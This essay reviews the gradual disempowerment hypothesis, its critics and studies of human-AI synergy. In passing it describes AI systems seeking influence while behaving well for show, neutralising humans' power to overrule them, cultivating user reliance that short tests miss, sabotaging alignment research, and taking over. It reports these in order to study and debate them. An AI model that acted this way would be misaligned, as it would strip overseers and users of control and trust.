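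Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. People also did most of the spreading, so the case shows that a pattern AI systems easily reproduce can persist, but not yet that it can persist without people.

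The pressure to adopt AI is weaker in culture than in business because refusing it doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Someone who refuses an AI companion or tutor still gives up patience and attention that few human friends could match, and may feel left out as more of social life passes through such systems.

Governments need taxes, officials, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. A country that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Taxes on the profits of automated companies could supply the revenue, and AI could take over surveillance and policing and draft and interpret the laws.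 Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and need their citizens less.

A country that keeps people in charge of its defence and planning may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. AI officials may also appeal to rulers because they don't take bribes, build factions or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. The argument from competition is strongest for companies and armies, which can disappear if they fall behind, and weakest for culture.

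### How a loss in one area weakens the others

These systems can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. But the same connections can carry harmful influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its profits to sway legislators and public attitudes. Doctors, campaigners and voters later won restrictions on smoking, but they did so while politicians and companies still needed people, and the hypothesis concerns what happens when that stops being true.

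Repairing one system can also overload another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People still have money to spend, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their earnings. Their security then depends on the state treating them well, which it has less reason to do. A similar problem arises if the government protects people from manipulative AI content, because officials then decide what citizens may see and hear. Giving voters more direct power would not straightforwardly solve this, because any views that AI-driven culture had persuaded them to adopt would then have more influence over the state.

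*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern the state and the economy, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad regulation and still faster adoption of AI. As evidence that this is already happening, the paper claims that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only a work from 2014. Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to adopt AI to act on every system at once, so their argument doesn't depend on a single starting point. This is also their best reason for thinking that the checks might fail together. A society can use a healthy government to repair a broken market, but that is much harder when both are drifting for the same reason.

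### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the society around them is rich and capable.

People's share of the economy could shrink so much that they can afford less of what they need, even as their income grows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people control how 90 of them are used. Later it produces 1,000, and people control 180. They have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%. If the price of land, which nobody can make more of, has risen tenfold along with the economy, people's doubled income buys a fifth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues expect land, energy and raw materials to become less affordable in this way if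 AI systems can put them to more profitable use. People might then have trouble paying for food even while entertainment is almost free.

They point to the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped many of these communities make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In politics, relative disempowerment might bring less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Disempowerment would become absolute if citizens could no longer understand the law without AI, or if the state treated human input as a source of error or a security risk.

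Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as giving people what they want, which is the preference view of human interests. But they also call relative disempowerment an enormous loss even where quality of life doesn't fall, because people could no longer direct resources toward ends they had chosen. This concern is about people having a say, so someone who cares only about welfare could accept all their predictions about influence and still regard relative disempowerment as harmless. That person would still have a practical reason to worry, because people who have lost their influence would be badly placed to stop relative disempowerment from becoming absolute.

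### Why obedient AI systems would not prevent it

As in the overfished port, every AI system may do exactly what it is asked, but here people lose their leverage. A haulage firm's system cuts costs, a ministry's system predicts protests, and a streaming company's system keeps subscribers watching. Nobody has asked for a society in which people have no influence, but nobody has forbidden it either. A haulage firm that told its system to keep the human drivers would lose contracts to one that didn't.

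The hypothesis differs on this point from its main forerunner, *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a slow catastrophe caused by machine learning's strength at goals that people can easily measure. A system can learn by trial and error what will make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer may at first do so by preventing crime, but eventually it does so by hiding its failures and intimidating those who complain. People notice such problems and choose better measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct.

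*What failure looks like* describes a second danger, that training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them get it. Christiano presents both dangers as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", the task of making AI systems try to do what their users want. Claim 4 takes up the worry about badly chosen goals, but Kulveit and colleagues think drift can occur even if researchers succeed in aligning each individual AI system, so a reader could accept Christiano's account and reject theirs.

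In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focuses on the processes that AI systems take part in rather than on individual systems. He compares such a process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. To stop one friend from reaching the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

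Critch applies this to an imagined "production web". Companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and utilities increasingly trade with each other, until together they can operate without anyone outside the web. Their goods are so cheap that courts, which look for harm to consumers, can't find any. In the end the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. Critch tells two other versions with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, banks and regulators try to keep up while some countries relax their rules to attract business.

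The outcome stays the same in each retelling because Critch wrote it that way, so the retellings illustrate the idea without testing it. They do show a real weakness in any plan to fix one AI system or one company at a time, because competition will reward whoever takes its place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside. Kulveit and colleagues quote his later estimate, from 2024, of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is a personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

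### Losing influence without competition

Several papers from 2026 describe ways for people to lose influence that don't depend on rivalry between firms or states. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a single AI system whose goals include human welfare. Whatever its other goals, the possibility that people will overrule it is a disadvantage. If its objective measures how well people live but puts little value on their power to overrule it, the system can rationally keep that power as a formality while making it ineffective. The town that handed its budget to a benevolent AI system could end up in the same position without ever voting to dissolve its council. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route to this end state, and *The Veto Variable* treats the agreement as evidence that the end state itself deserves attention. That seems fair as a guide to research, though having two possible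 routes to an outcome doesn't make it likely unless at least one of them is likely.

People might also give up control to an AI system that can only offer advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later the driver can't work out the route alone. Oberman models reliance as the fraction of behaviour, ε, that follows the advice, and lets it change from one round to the next:

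*next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)*

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 19% after two and about 65% after ten.

Oberman then asks what an adviser would do if its reward were the user's approval in each round. Building reliance gives up some approval now for more later, so the adviser gains from it only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy never includes cultivating reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. A developer who tested the system only in short sessions would see no sign of the problem. Checking individual messages might not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Resetting the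 adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

These are mathematical results about a simplified person who either obeys the advice or ignores it. Real people also learn from advice and use it to form their own plans, which Oberman leaves out. The model has only one adviser and one user, so a further argument would have to show how millions of such relationships add up to a loss of influence over institutions.

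Sahoo (2026) makes part of that argument in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, which examines what happens to skills inside institutions. AI systems that select information that holds attention push governments from one visible crisis to the next. Human deliberation starts to seem slow and expensive, so officials skip it. The analysts who could have planned ahead move to emergency work or leave, and after enough cycles no one is left who can challenge an AI system's recommendations. The values built into those systems then stay fixed while people's values change.

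This is a serious difficulty for the view that good institutions can keep a mixed society aligned, because appeals, audits and independent reviews all require people capable of carrying them out. Sahoo's simulation puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away without safeguards of this kind and 25 to 35 years away with them. But those numbers come from equations Sahoo chose, and the paper includes no test of them against the history of any real institution. They illustrate how a safeguard could delay a decline without preventing it, but provide little evidence of when a decline would occur.

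### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy and are frank about the limits of each.

| Remedy | Examples | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Measure people's influence | Track AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws | Necessary but difficult, because there is often no outside standard to measure against |
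| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue they generate | Mostly a stopgap, since costly rules invite evasion and countries that act alone may fall behind |
| Strengthen people's influence | Make democracy faster and more representative, keep laws understandable, and develop AI delegates that speak for individuals | Needed, but making systems easier to influence is not enough |
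| Align the whole system | Study how to preserve human values across a society of people and AI systems | Probably essential, but there is no compelling picture yet of what success would look like |

They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, although they believe it is still possible to intervene.

Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracked signs of it in real conversations with a chatbot, such as users adopting distorted beliefs or acting against their own values. Most of the signs became more common over the period studied, and the adoption of distorted beliefs rose markedly from June 2025. The share of conversations with signs that the user was moderately vulnerable reached about 4% by November. These trends come from conversations that users had chosen to rate, which may differ from the rest. They also concern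 a chatbot's effect on individual users, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether people as a whole are losing control of companies and governments. A society could let an AI system control its budget even if very few chatbot users held distorted beliefs.

Sahoo wants to preserve people's abilities by deliberately accepting some inefficiency. Governments would protect the budgets of bodies that plan for the long term, and would reserve certain important decisions for human deliberation even when AI could decide faster. People would keep their ability to govern through practice. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put those who adopt such measures at a disadvantage, so the proposal would probably need agreement between rival states.

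AI delegates would lessen that drawback, because they could represent people in negotiations that are too fast or too complicated for people to follow. A delegate is useful only if it reliably does what its user intends, so this remedy needs individual alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues don't think is enough. If everyone has a loyal and capable delegate, the delegates might negotiate the catch limit that the skippers never managed to agree on, or they might help each skipper get round it.

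## The view that aligned individual AI systems and ordinary politics are enough

Some people expect loyal AI delegates to agree on the catch limit rather than help each skipper get around it. They think that if each AI system is aligned, people can handle the remaining problems as they have handled earlier ones, through elections, courts, regulation, bargaining and protest. The best arguments for this position come from several critics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, who agree on little else. Some of them expect serious trouble from other sources.

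### Owners with honest advisers

One of the more detailed critiques is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages and asks who would get the money instead. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, so profits replace wages and humanity's share of income stays the same. Competition needn't change this, because an owner can tell her AI systems to make as much money as possible, never interfere with them, and still keep all of it.

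Davidson expects that even if AI systems earned wages, their pay would fall to roughly the cost of running them, since anyone with enough computer chips could make another copy of the worker. A system that spends all its pay on computing has nothing left to save. If wages stayed above the running cost, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

All this concerns humanity as a whole, but only a small fraction of people own much capital. Davidson agrees that economic power would become very concentrated and that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they don't need, but he doubts that the process would also disempower the people at the top. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If researchers have solved alignment, each leader can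 also ask a truthful AI adviser whether the current course ends in disaster, and each has selfish reasons to listen to the answer.

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He wrote this after a couple of days spent on the paper, in notes he calls very rough. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a personal estimate of a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because in the future Duvenaud considers most likely, society goes some way toward gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment or loses control to a faster takeover.

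Davidson also thinks it helps that the loss of influence would be gradual, because people would have years to study the problem with the help of AI systems, whereas resistance to a coup may come too late. He finds the hypothesis most distinctive when AI systems are slightly misaligned, so that they don't try to seize power but don't fully serve their users either. He suspects this wouldn't last, because companies would assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, and reasonably loyal systems would make their successors more loyal. If the systems sabotaged that research instead, the problem would be the more familiar one of AI seeking power.

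### What ownership and advice depend on

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied under Davidson's essay that shares and tax-funded payments have value only while a state enforces property rights and collects taxes, so moving people from wages to dividends makes them depend more on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another defender of the hypothesis made the good reply that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. Davidson's partial remedy is for the government to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then not need redistribution every year, though they would still need courts to protect their shares.

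The same defender noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were all private companies in 2025. But another participant observed that these restrictions applied to AI systems at least as much as to people. The example therefore supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth better than it supports the idea that everyone would be disempowered.

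Legal ownership can also become a formality. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected money that medieval kings could spend, but the present king has almost no say over the money it collects. Duvenaud adds the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

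A reader of the exchange with Davidson objected that kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI, which gave later British kings good reason to yield peacefully. The reader therefore thought the history of monarchy resembled a violent AI takeover more than gradual disempowerment, and that culture offered a better parallel. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats who read them came to believe that commoners should have more power. AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch might similarly persuade people that AI systems should have more power.

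Davidson expects human customers to prevent this, because they will still choose what to watch, and people who choose badly will visibly suffer and lose status. Kulveit objects that culture shapes the preferences behind those choices. His example is anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, which he thinks influence Elon Musk's views. Davidson replies that people would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. Those owners could stop harmful content, but they might not want to if they profit from it, as the human shareholders of a company that sells clickbait do.

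Davidson's case requires that truthful advisers be available and that leaders believe them. He tests this in a scenario in which alignment is solved. Honest AI systems embarrass the companies that make them, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. The companies stop selling truthful AI and then, to avoid admitting this even internally, stop using it themselves. Eventually only a small minority of people still want the truth, and everyone else takes their warnings as attacks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still doubts that it is a large risk. Companies need AI systems to be accurate wherever someone can check the answers, that honesty might carry over to other subjects, and employees would have strong reasons to want honest AI.

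Leaders might also proceed despite a warning. One of the paper's co-authors imagined a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system then take over the domain and do as it likes. Each ruler who accepts such a deal gains an advantage now, which pushes others to do the same. Davidson objects that if alignment were solved, a ruler could hand over to a system that represented the ruler's own interests. The co-author worries more that safe systems will perform much worse than unsafe ones, so that competition stops people from using an alignment solution they already have.

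Much then depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a company back once or continually. A company that gives up 5% of its size once for safety will still be 95% as large as an otherwise identical rival twenty years later. A company that falls another 5% behind every year will be only 36% as large. Davidson's optimism about leaders fits the first case much better than the second, and neither side has measured the loss.

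Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean roughly that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything outrageous. He concedes that if alignment meant carrying out what humanity would want on careful reflection, gradual disempowerment would require misalignment. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, because Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI even on Kulveit's weaker definition.

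Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about whom a government's AI systems would obey. Kulveit expects them to serve the institution. In his view, if they serve the state in general, the officials nominally in charge end up approving decisions they don't make, and if they serve one president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals, or why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit also doesn't consider the case where a legislature or court shares control of the systems, and republics usually avoid both outcomes by sharing control in this way. But officials can change a system's goals only if they understand what it is doing and have the authority to interfere, and both become harder to keep as officials hand over more of the work to AI.

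### People who resist

Most of the exchange with Davidson concerns owners and rulers, but Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, focuses more on everyone else. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, he argues that gradual scenarios include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. They omit negative feedback, which pushes a system back when it moves too far, as a thermostat does. People in these scenarios are mostly onlookers, whereas in the past people have repeatedly organised against disruptive technologies.

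This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss how governments restrain markets and how public opinion restrains governments. But they say little about who would fight whom over AI, and they assume that automated security forces could contain a revolt. Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could lead to a different outcome.

People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right, so a widespread belief that AI will take people's jobs could produce a political reaction before AI takes many of them. Whether this happens depends on organisations, money and political opportunities. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy.

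Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, as happened with railway gauges. Britain made one of its rival gauges standard by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped establish the same gauge in the United States, which had used more than twenty others. Choices about who may inspect or copy AI models could last as long. The European Union, China and the United States will make these choices differently because they have different traditions of regulation and welfare. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world.

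The last mechanism is psychological. People who grow up with AI companions may become attached to them and defend them politically. Others may find the same systems controlling, and Jedlička expects reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, to feed a backlash.

Jedlička's main historical case is English machine-breaking. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, attacked the machines that were replacing them. In the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, farm workers destroyed threshing machines. These revolts show that people do not always accept such changes passively, but they are poor evidence that resistance succeeds, because the machines stayed and, as Jedlička himself says, the revolts' direct effects were often short-lived. He thinks today's workers have better prospects, since they are often highly skilled and may find it easier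 to organise, and he cites the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI.

But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Studios still need writers, so the writers' success doesn't count against the hypothesis. Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" offers a way around this difficulty. He uses the term for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it exists. People who resist at that stage still have their jobs, votes and skills to bargain with.

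Duvenaud gave two reasons to doubt this a year before Jedlička's paper appeared. First, the early stages may be pleasant, with cheap goods and much better services, and contented people seldom revolt. Second, when perhaps 30–40% of people later have no work and plenty of time to protest, governments may find that they cannot tolerate today's level of civil disobedience. Resistance will then lead to a loss of political freedom, because governments will restrict protest and will no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. Duvenaud does not consider that governments might make concessions instead, as they often have when a crackdown looked risky.

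Jedlička admits that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that earlier societies' escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another. His argument suggests that a single smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but many of the alternatives involve violence, so it offers only limited comfort to someone who hopes that ordinary politics will be enough.

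### Whether people have control now, and whether they should keep it

People can lose control only if they already have it. David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), complained that the debate presupposes control that people currently have, without defining it clearly. One could go further and argue that schools, news media and legislatures already serve ordinary people badly, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

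This makes it harder to blame future losses on AI, but the hypothesis could still be true, because it requires only that people have some influence left to lose. This also doesn't help the case for ordinary politics, because voters and legislatures that can't correct existing problems are unlikely to protect people from new ones.

Other critics accept that people would hand decisions to AI systems but deny that this is bad. Davidson points out that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If aligned AI systems have better judgment and pursue their users' goals, following them could give people more effective control over events. He compares insisting that humans make the decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the important ones.

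The comparison is useful because parents' authority over a child is supposed to end. Handing over a decision that can be taken back is like employing a lawyer or a pilot, which most people do without feeling disempowered. The town that gave an AI system permanent control of its budget gave up the ability to take that control back. Davidson's case is strong for arrangements that people can reverse. For permanent ones, it depends on how sure people can be that the system is aligned, and he allows that handing over control may require a higher standard of alignment than not seeking power.

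The AI researcher Matthew Barnett went further in a January 2025 forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, arguing that a peaceful decline in human power could be good overall. Britain's aristocrats lost much of their relative power in the Industrial Revolution, but they did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AI systems might likewise prosper and trade with people, benefiting both. If AI systems have interests of their own, an impartial observer should count those too, just as parents let children grow up and pursue goals the parents don't share.

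Ian Turner, another participant, asked what people would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would still own land, businesses and investments, much as retired people live without working. Turner doubted that the law could bind machines much more capable than people, since chimpanzees and dolphins could never have used it to keep people out of their habitats. He also thought that machines would invest better and eventually own everything. Davidson's answer, that people would have AI systems investing for them, meets this last point only if those systems work for people. Barnett was discussing systems that pursue separate goals, so his defence is hard to combine with Davidson's.

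Barnett finds the example of the aristocracy reassuring, while Duvenaud treats it as a warning. The example is more reassuring about status than about safety. Former aristocrats lived among people with the same physical needs, and their children could find jobs. Neither would be true for people living among machines that competed with them for the same land and energy.

Duvenaud responds to the moral argument by saying that people should keep control because they are uncertain what would be best. They could still choose later to give the future to machines, whereas blind competition might produce a future that nobody endorses. Wiblin suggested that such a future could still be good if some things have value whatever people think, or if AI systems have experiences that matter. Duvenaud regards a good future that arrives through human ruin as a strange corner case. His argument for keeping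 control is reasonable for someone who is unsure about the interests of machines, but it won't satisfy someone who already gives them the same weight as human interests, because it lets people decide for both.

### Whether AI systems would have to collude

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to the hypothesis in February 2025 in a short Marginal Revolution blog post, *Gradual Empowerment?*. He called it one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. He asked when humans were ever in control, and pointed out that developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money, which suggested a future with many AI systems, many human owners and plenty of checks and balances.

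Cowen's most interesting argument is that any individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI, yet societies rarely unite this way except against serious criminals. He adds that rich people don't collude much against the rest, especially across borders, and that American and Chinese AI systems seem unlikely to collude with each other. He finds no serious argument in the paper that a critical mass of AI systems would combine against people. Barnett similarly argues that the law protects individuals who could never defend themselves against everyone else.

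Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence as many systems come to rely on them less. This can happen without any conspiracy among machines, just as fishing skippers can empty a sea without colluding. Rivalry between AI systems is a good safeguard against conspiracy, but systems that keep each other in check need not serve people.

Cowen's lone individual also has protections that people might lose if the hypothesis is right. Other people rely on the same laws, so they have reason to object when someone harms him by breaking them, and he is usually useful to others as a worker, customer or voter. If people in general stopped being useful, these protections would weaken for everyone at once. Still, Cowen's observation shows that people can be safe without being powerful. Neither his post nor the paper settles how far that safety depends on their usefulness, which is a historical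 question.

### The premises in dispute

Both sides can accept that AI could take over most paid work, and Davidson accepts that most people could lose a lot of influence. Of the paper's six claims, these critics mainly dispute the ones about why institutions serve people, whether losses reinforce each other, and whether the result would be permanent and catastrophic. Not every critic rejects all the premises below.

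| Premise | Gradual disempowerment | Aligned AI and ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|
| Why the powerful treat people well | Mainly because they need people's work, money or consent | Law, ownership and rivalry among the powerful can protect people nobody needs |
| What legal ownership gives | Less and less real control, as owners stop understanding or directing what they own | Lasting control, because aligned AI systems act for their owners |
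| What leaders do with honest warnings | They may not receive them, may disbelieve them, or may fear falling behind | They have selfish reasons to seek them out and a small enough group to coordinate |
| What keeping people in charge costs | A continuing disadvantage against rivals | A small or temporary cost that people can afford |
| What happens when people object | Resistance comes too late, or governments suppress it | It comes early enough to change the technology or the rules |
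| Whether losing control is bad in itself | Yes, because people can no longer choose or correct their future | Not if aligned systems decide better, or if people and AI systems both do well |

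## Whether people still add to what AI systems can do

How hard it is to keep people in charge depends largely on whether they improve the work. If radiologists and an AI system together read scans more accurately than the system does alone, a hospital that dismisses its radiologists will fall behind one that keeps them. If the radiologists make the readings worse, competition gives the hospital a reason to remove them, even if nobody there wants to. That would weaken the implicit alignment that comes from needing people's work. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks that people working with AI will at first outperform either alone, but that AI alone will eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

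Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone, while synergy means that they do better than whichever of the two does best alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 70% of tumours and an AI system finds 90%. She has the final word and replaces the system's reading with her own in one case out of five, but she is no better than chance at picking the cases it got wrong. Together they find 86% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70). This is a big improvement for a hospital that previously had only the radiologist, but once the hospital has the system, her involvement lowers the detection rate by four points. Hospitals competing on the quality of readings would therefore keep her only if there were synergy.

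### The average over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Each effect size compares performance under two conditions, such as essay marks with and without a chatbot. To put marks, error rates and completion times on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g = c × (first group's average − second group's average) ÷ standard deviation*

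The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and *c* is slightly below 1 to correct for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of about 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, a result called augmentation. The effect size was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which researchers conventionally call medium. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI system on its own. In those, the combination did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone, with an effect size of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so there was no synergy.

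These averages are a poor guide to any particular job. About 93% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance differences in who took part, so an average loss is compatible with synergy in many cases. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

AI helped people most on tasks where it outperformed them, and these were mainly decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis. People probably improved by adopting the AI's answers when these were better than their own. That is good for them, but it doesn't mean they contributed much to the result.

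Augmentation and synergy were both higher in experiments where people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different subtasks. Higher synergy may mean only a smaller loss, however. Dividing the labour could plausibly help, since a person with her own part of the job doesn't need to second-guess the machine on every answer. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the labour may have differed from the rest in other ways.

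The same researchers had reached a similar result in 2024 from 370 effect sizes, mostly on older, non-generative AI, with augmentation at 0.64 and synergy at −0.23. That synergy figure lies inside the newer interval, and the two reviews cover almost entirely different experiments, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people are falling further behind. The newer review does show that the loss wasn't limited to the older technology.

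AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts, then selected the 420 papers and extracted their numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on another company's model also checked 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, two models can make the same mistake, and checks this small could easily miss a systematic error. The agreement with the 2024 review, which people did by hand, is more reassuring than any of these checks.

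### Learning when to trust the machine

The radiologist in the example loses four points because she can't tell when to overrule the system. Perhaps people can learn this, but most experiments have given them little chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies behind the 2024 result. Participants typically came for one session, got no practice and made about 30 judgements. Only 10 of the studies gave them the right answers afterwards.

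Synergy was 0.12 in the studies with this feedback and −0.17 in those without it, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The estimated difference between the two groups was 0.34, with plausible values from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence that feedback matters is tentative.

The difference was larger when the AI system also explained its answers. Synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so explanations may help only people who have seen how often they turn out to be wrong. But the 0.30 estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the difference may come from easier tasks or better participants in the studies that provided it. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

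Feedback could also raise the combined score without people adding anything. In three studies with available records of each judgement, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with an AI system better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. A radiologist who learned this perfectly, and had nothing of her own to add, would accept every reading. The pair would then find 90% of tumours, the same as the system alone. This would eliminate the loss, but the hospital would have no reason to employ her for her readings. For synergy, she has to recognise at least some of the cases the system gets wrong.

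People seem to know things that AI systems miss. Berger and colleagues point out that synergy is well documented when people and AI judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. The theory of group judgement predicts this for members who make different mistakes. So part of the loss reported in the two reviews may come from giving one member the final word when that member can't tell whose answer is better. A better rule might recover some of what people know, although an organisation that adopted it would be using people as a source of data rather than as decision-makers.

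Feedback is also easier to arrange in a laboratory than at work. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning whether it rained, but an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done, and a planner may wait twenty years to see whether a new road was a mistake.

### A game that mixed groups won

The best evidence that people can still make a group better comes from a word game. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked players to find a hidden word such as "compass" or "lantern". After each guess, the player saw a score for how close the guess was in meaning to the hidden word. A program calculated this score from how words occur together in text. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. A new player took over each round, starting from the best guess passed on by the previous player.

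Some games had only human players, some had only copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some had both. In the mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or a copy of Gemini, and nobody told the people that some guesses came from AI. Mixed groups did best and AI-only groups did worst, measured by the top score in each round averaged over the game.

The copies of Gemini tended to get stuck. When given a hint, they nearly always tried closely related words, however bad the hint was. For "compass", they kept returning to groups of words such as musical instruments. People were more willing to abandon a poor hint and try something unrelated. Copies of Gemini scored much higher in groups with people than among themselves, whereas people scored about the same with or without Gemini.

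Any mixture of players might have had this effect, since two different AI models could also get each other unstuck. Li and colleagues therefore ran games in which half the players were Gemini and half were OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| Group | Average top score | Share of guesses in a game that were different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 29% |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 37% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
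| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |

Mixing the two models raised the score 7.5 points over Gemini alone, while mixing people with Gemini raised it 22.5. So variety among models accounts for perhaps a third of the benefit, and the rest came from something people did that neither model did. Making Gemini's guesses more random didn't help, nor did showing it the full history of the game or letting the copies pass on written advice.

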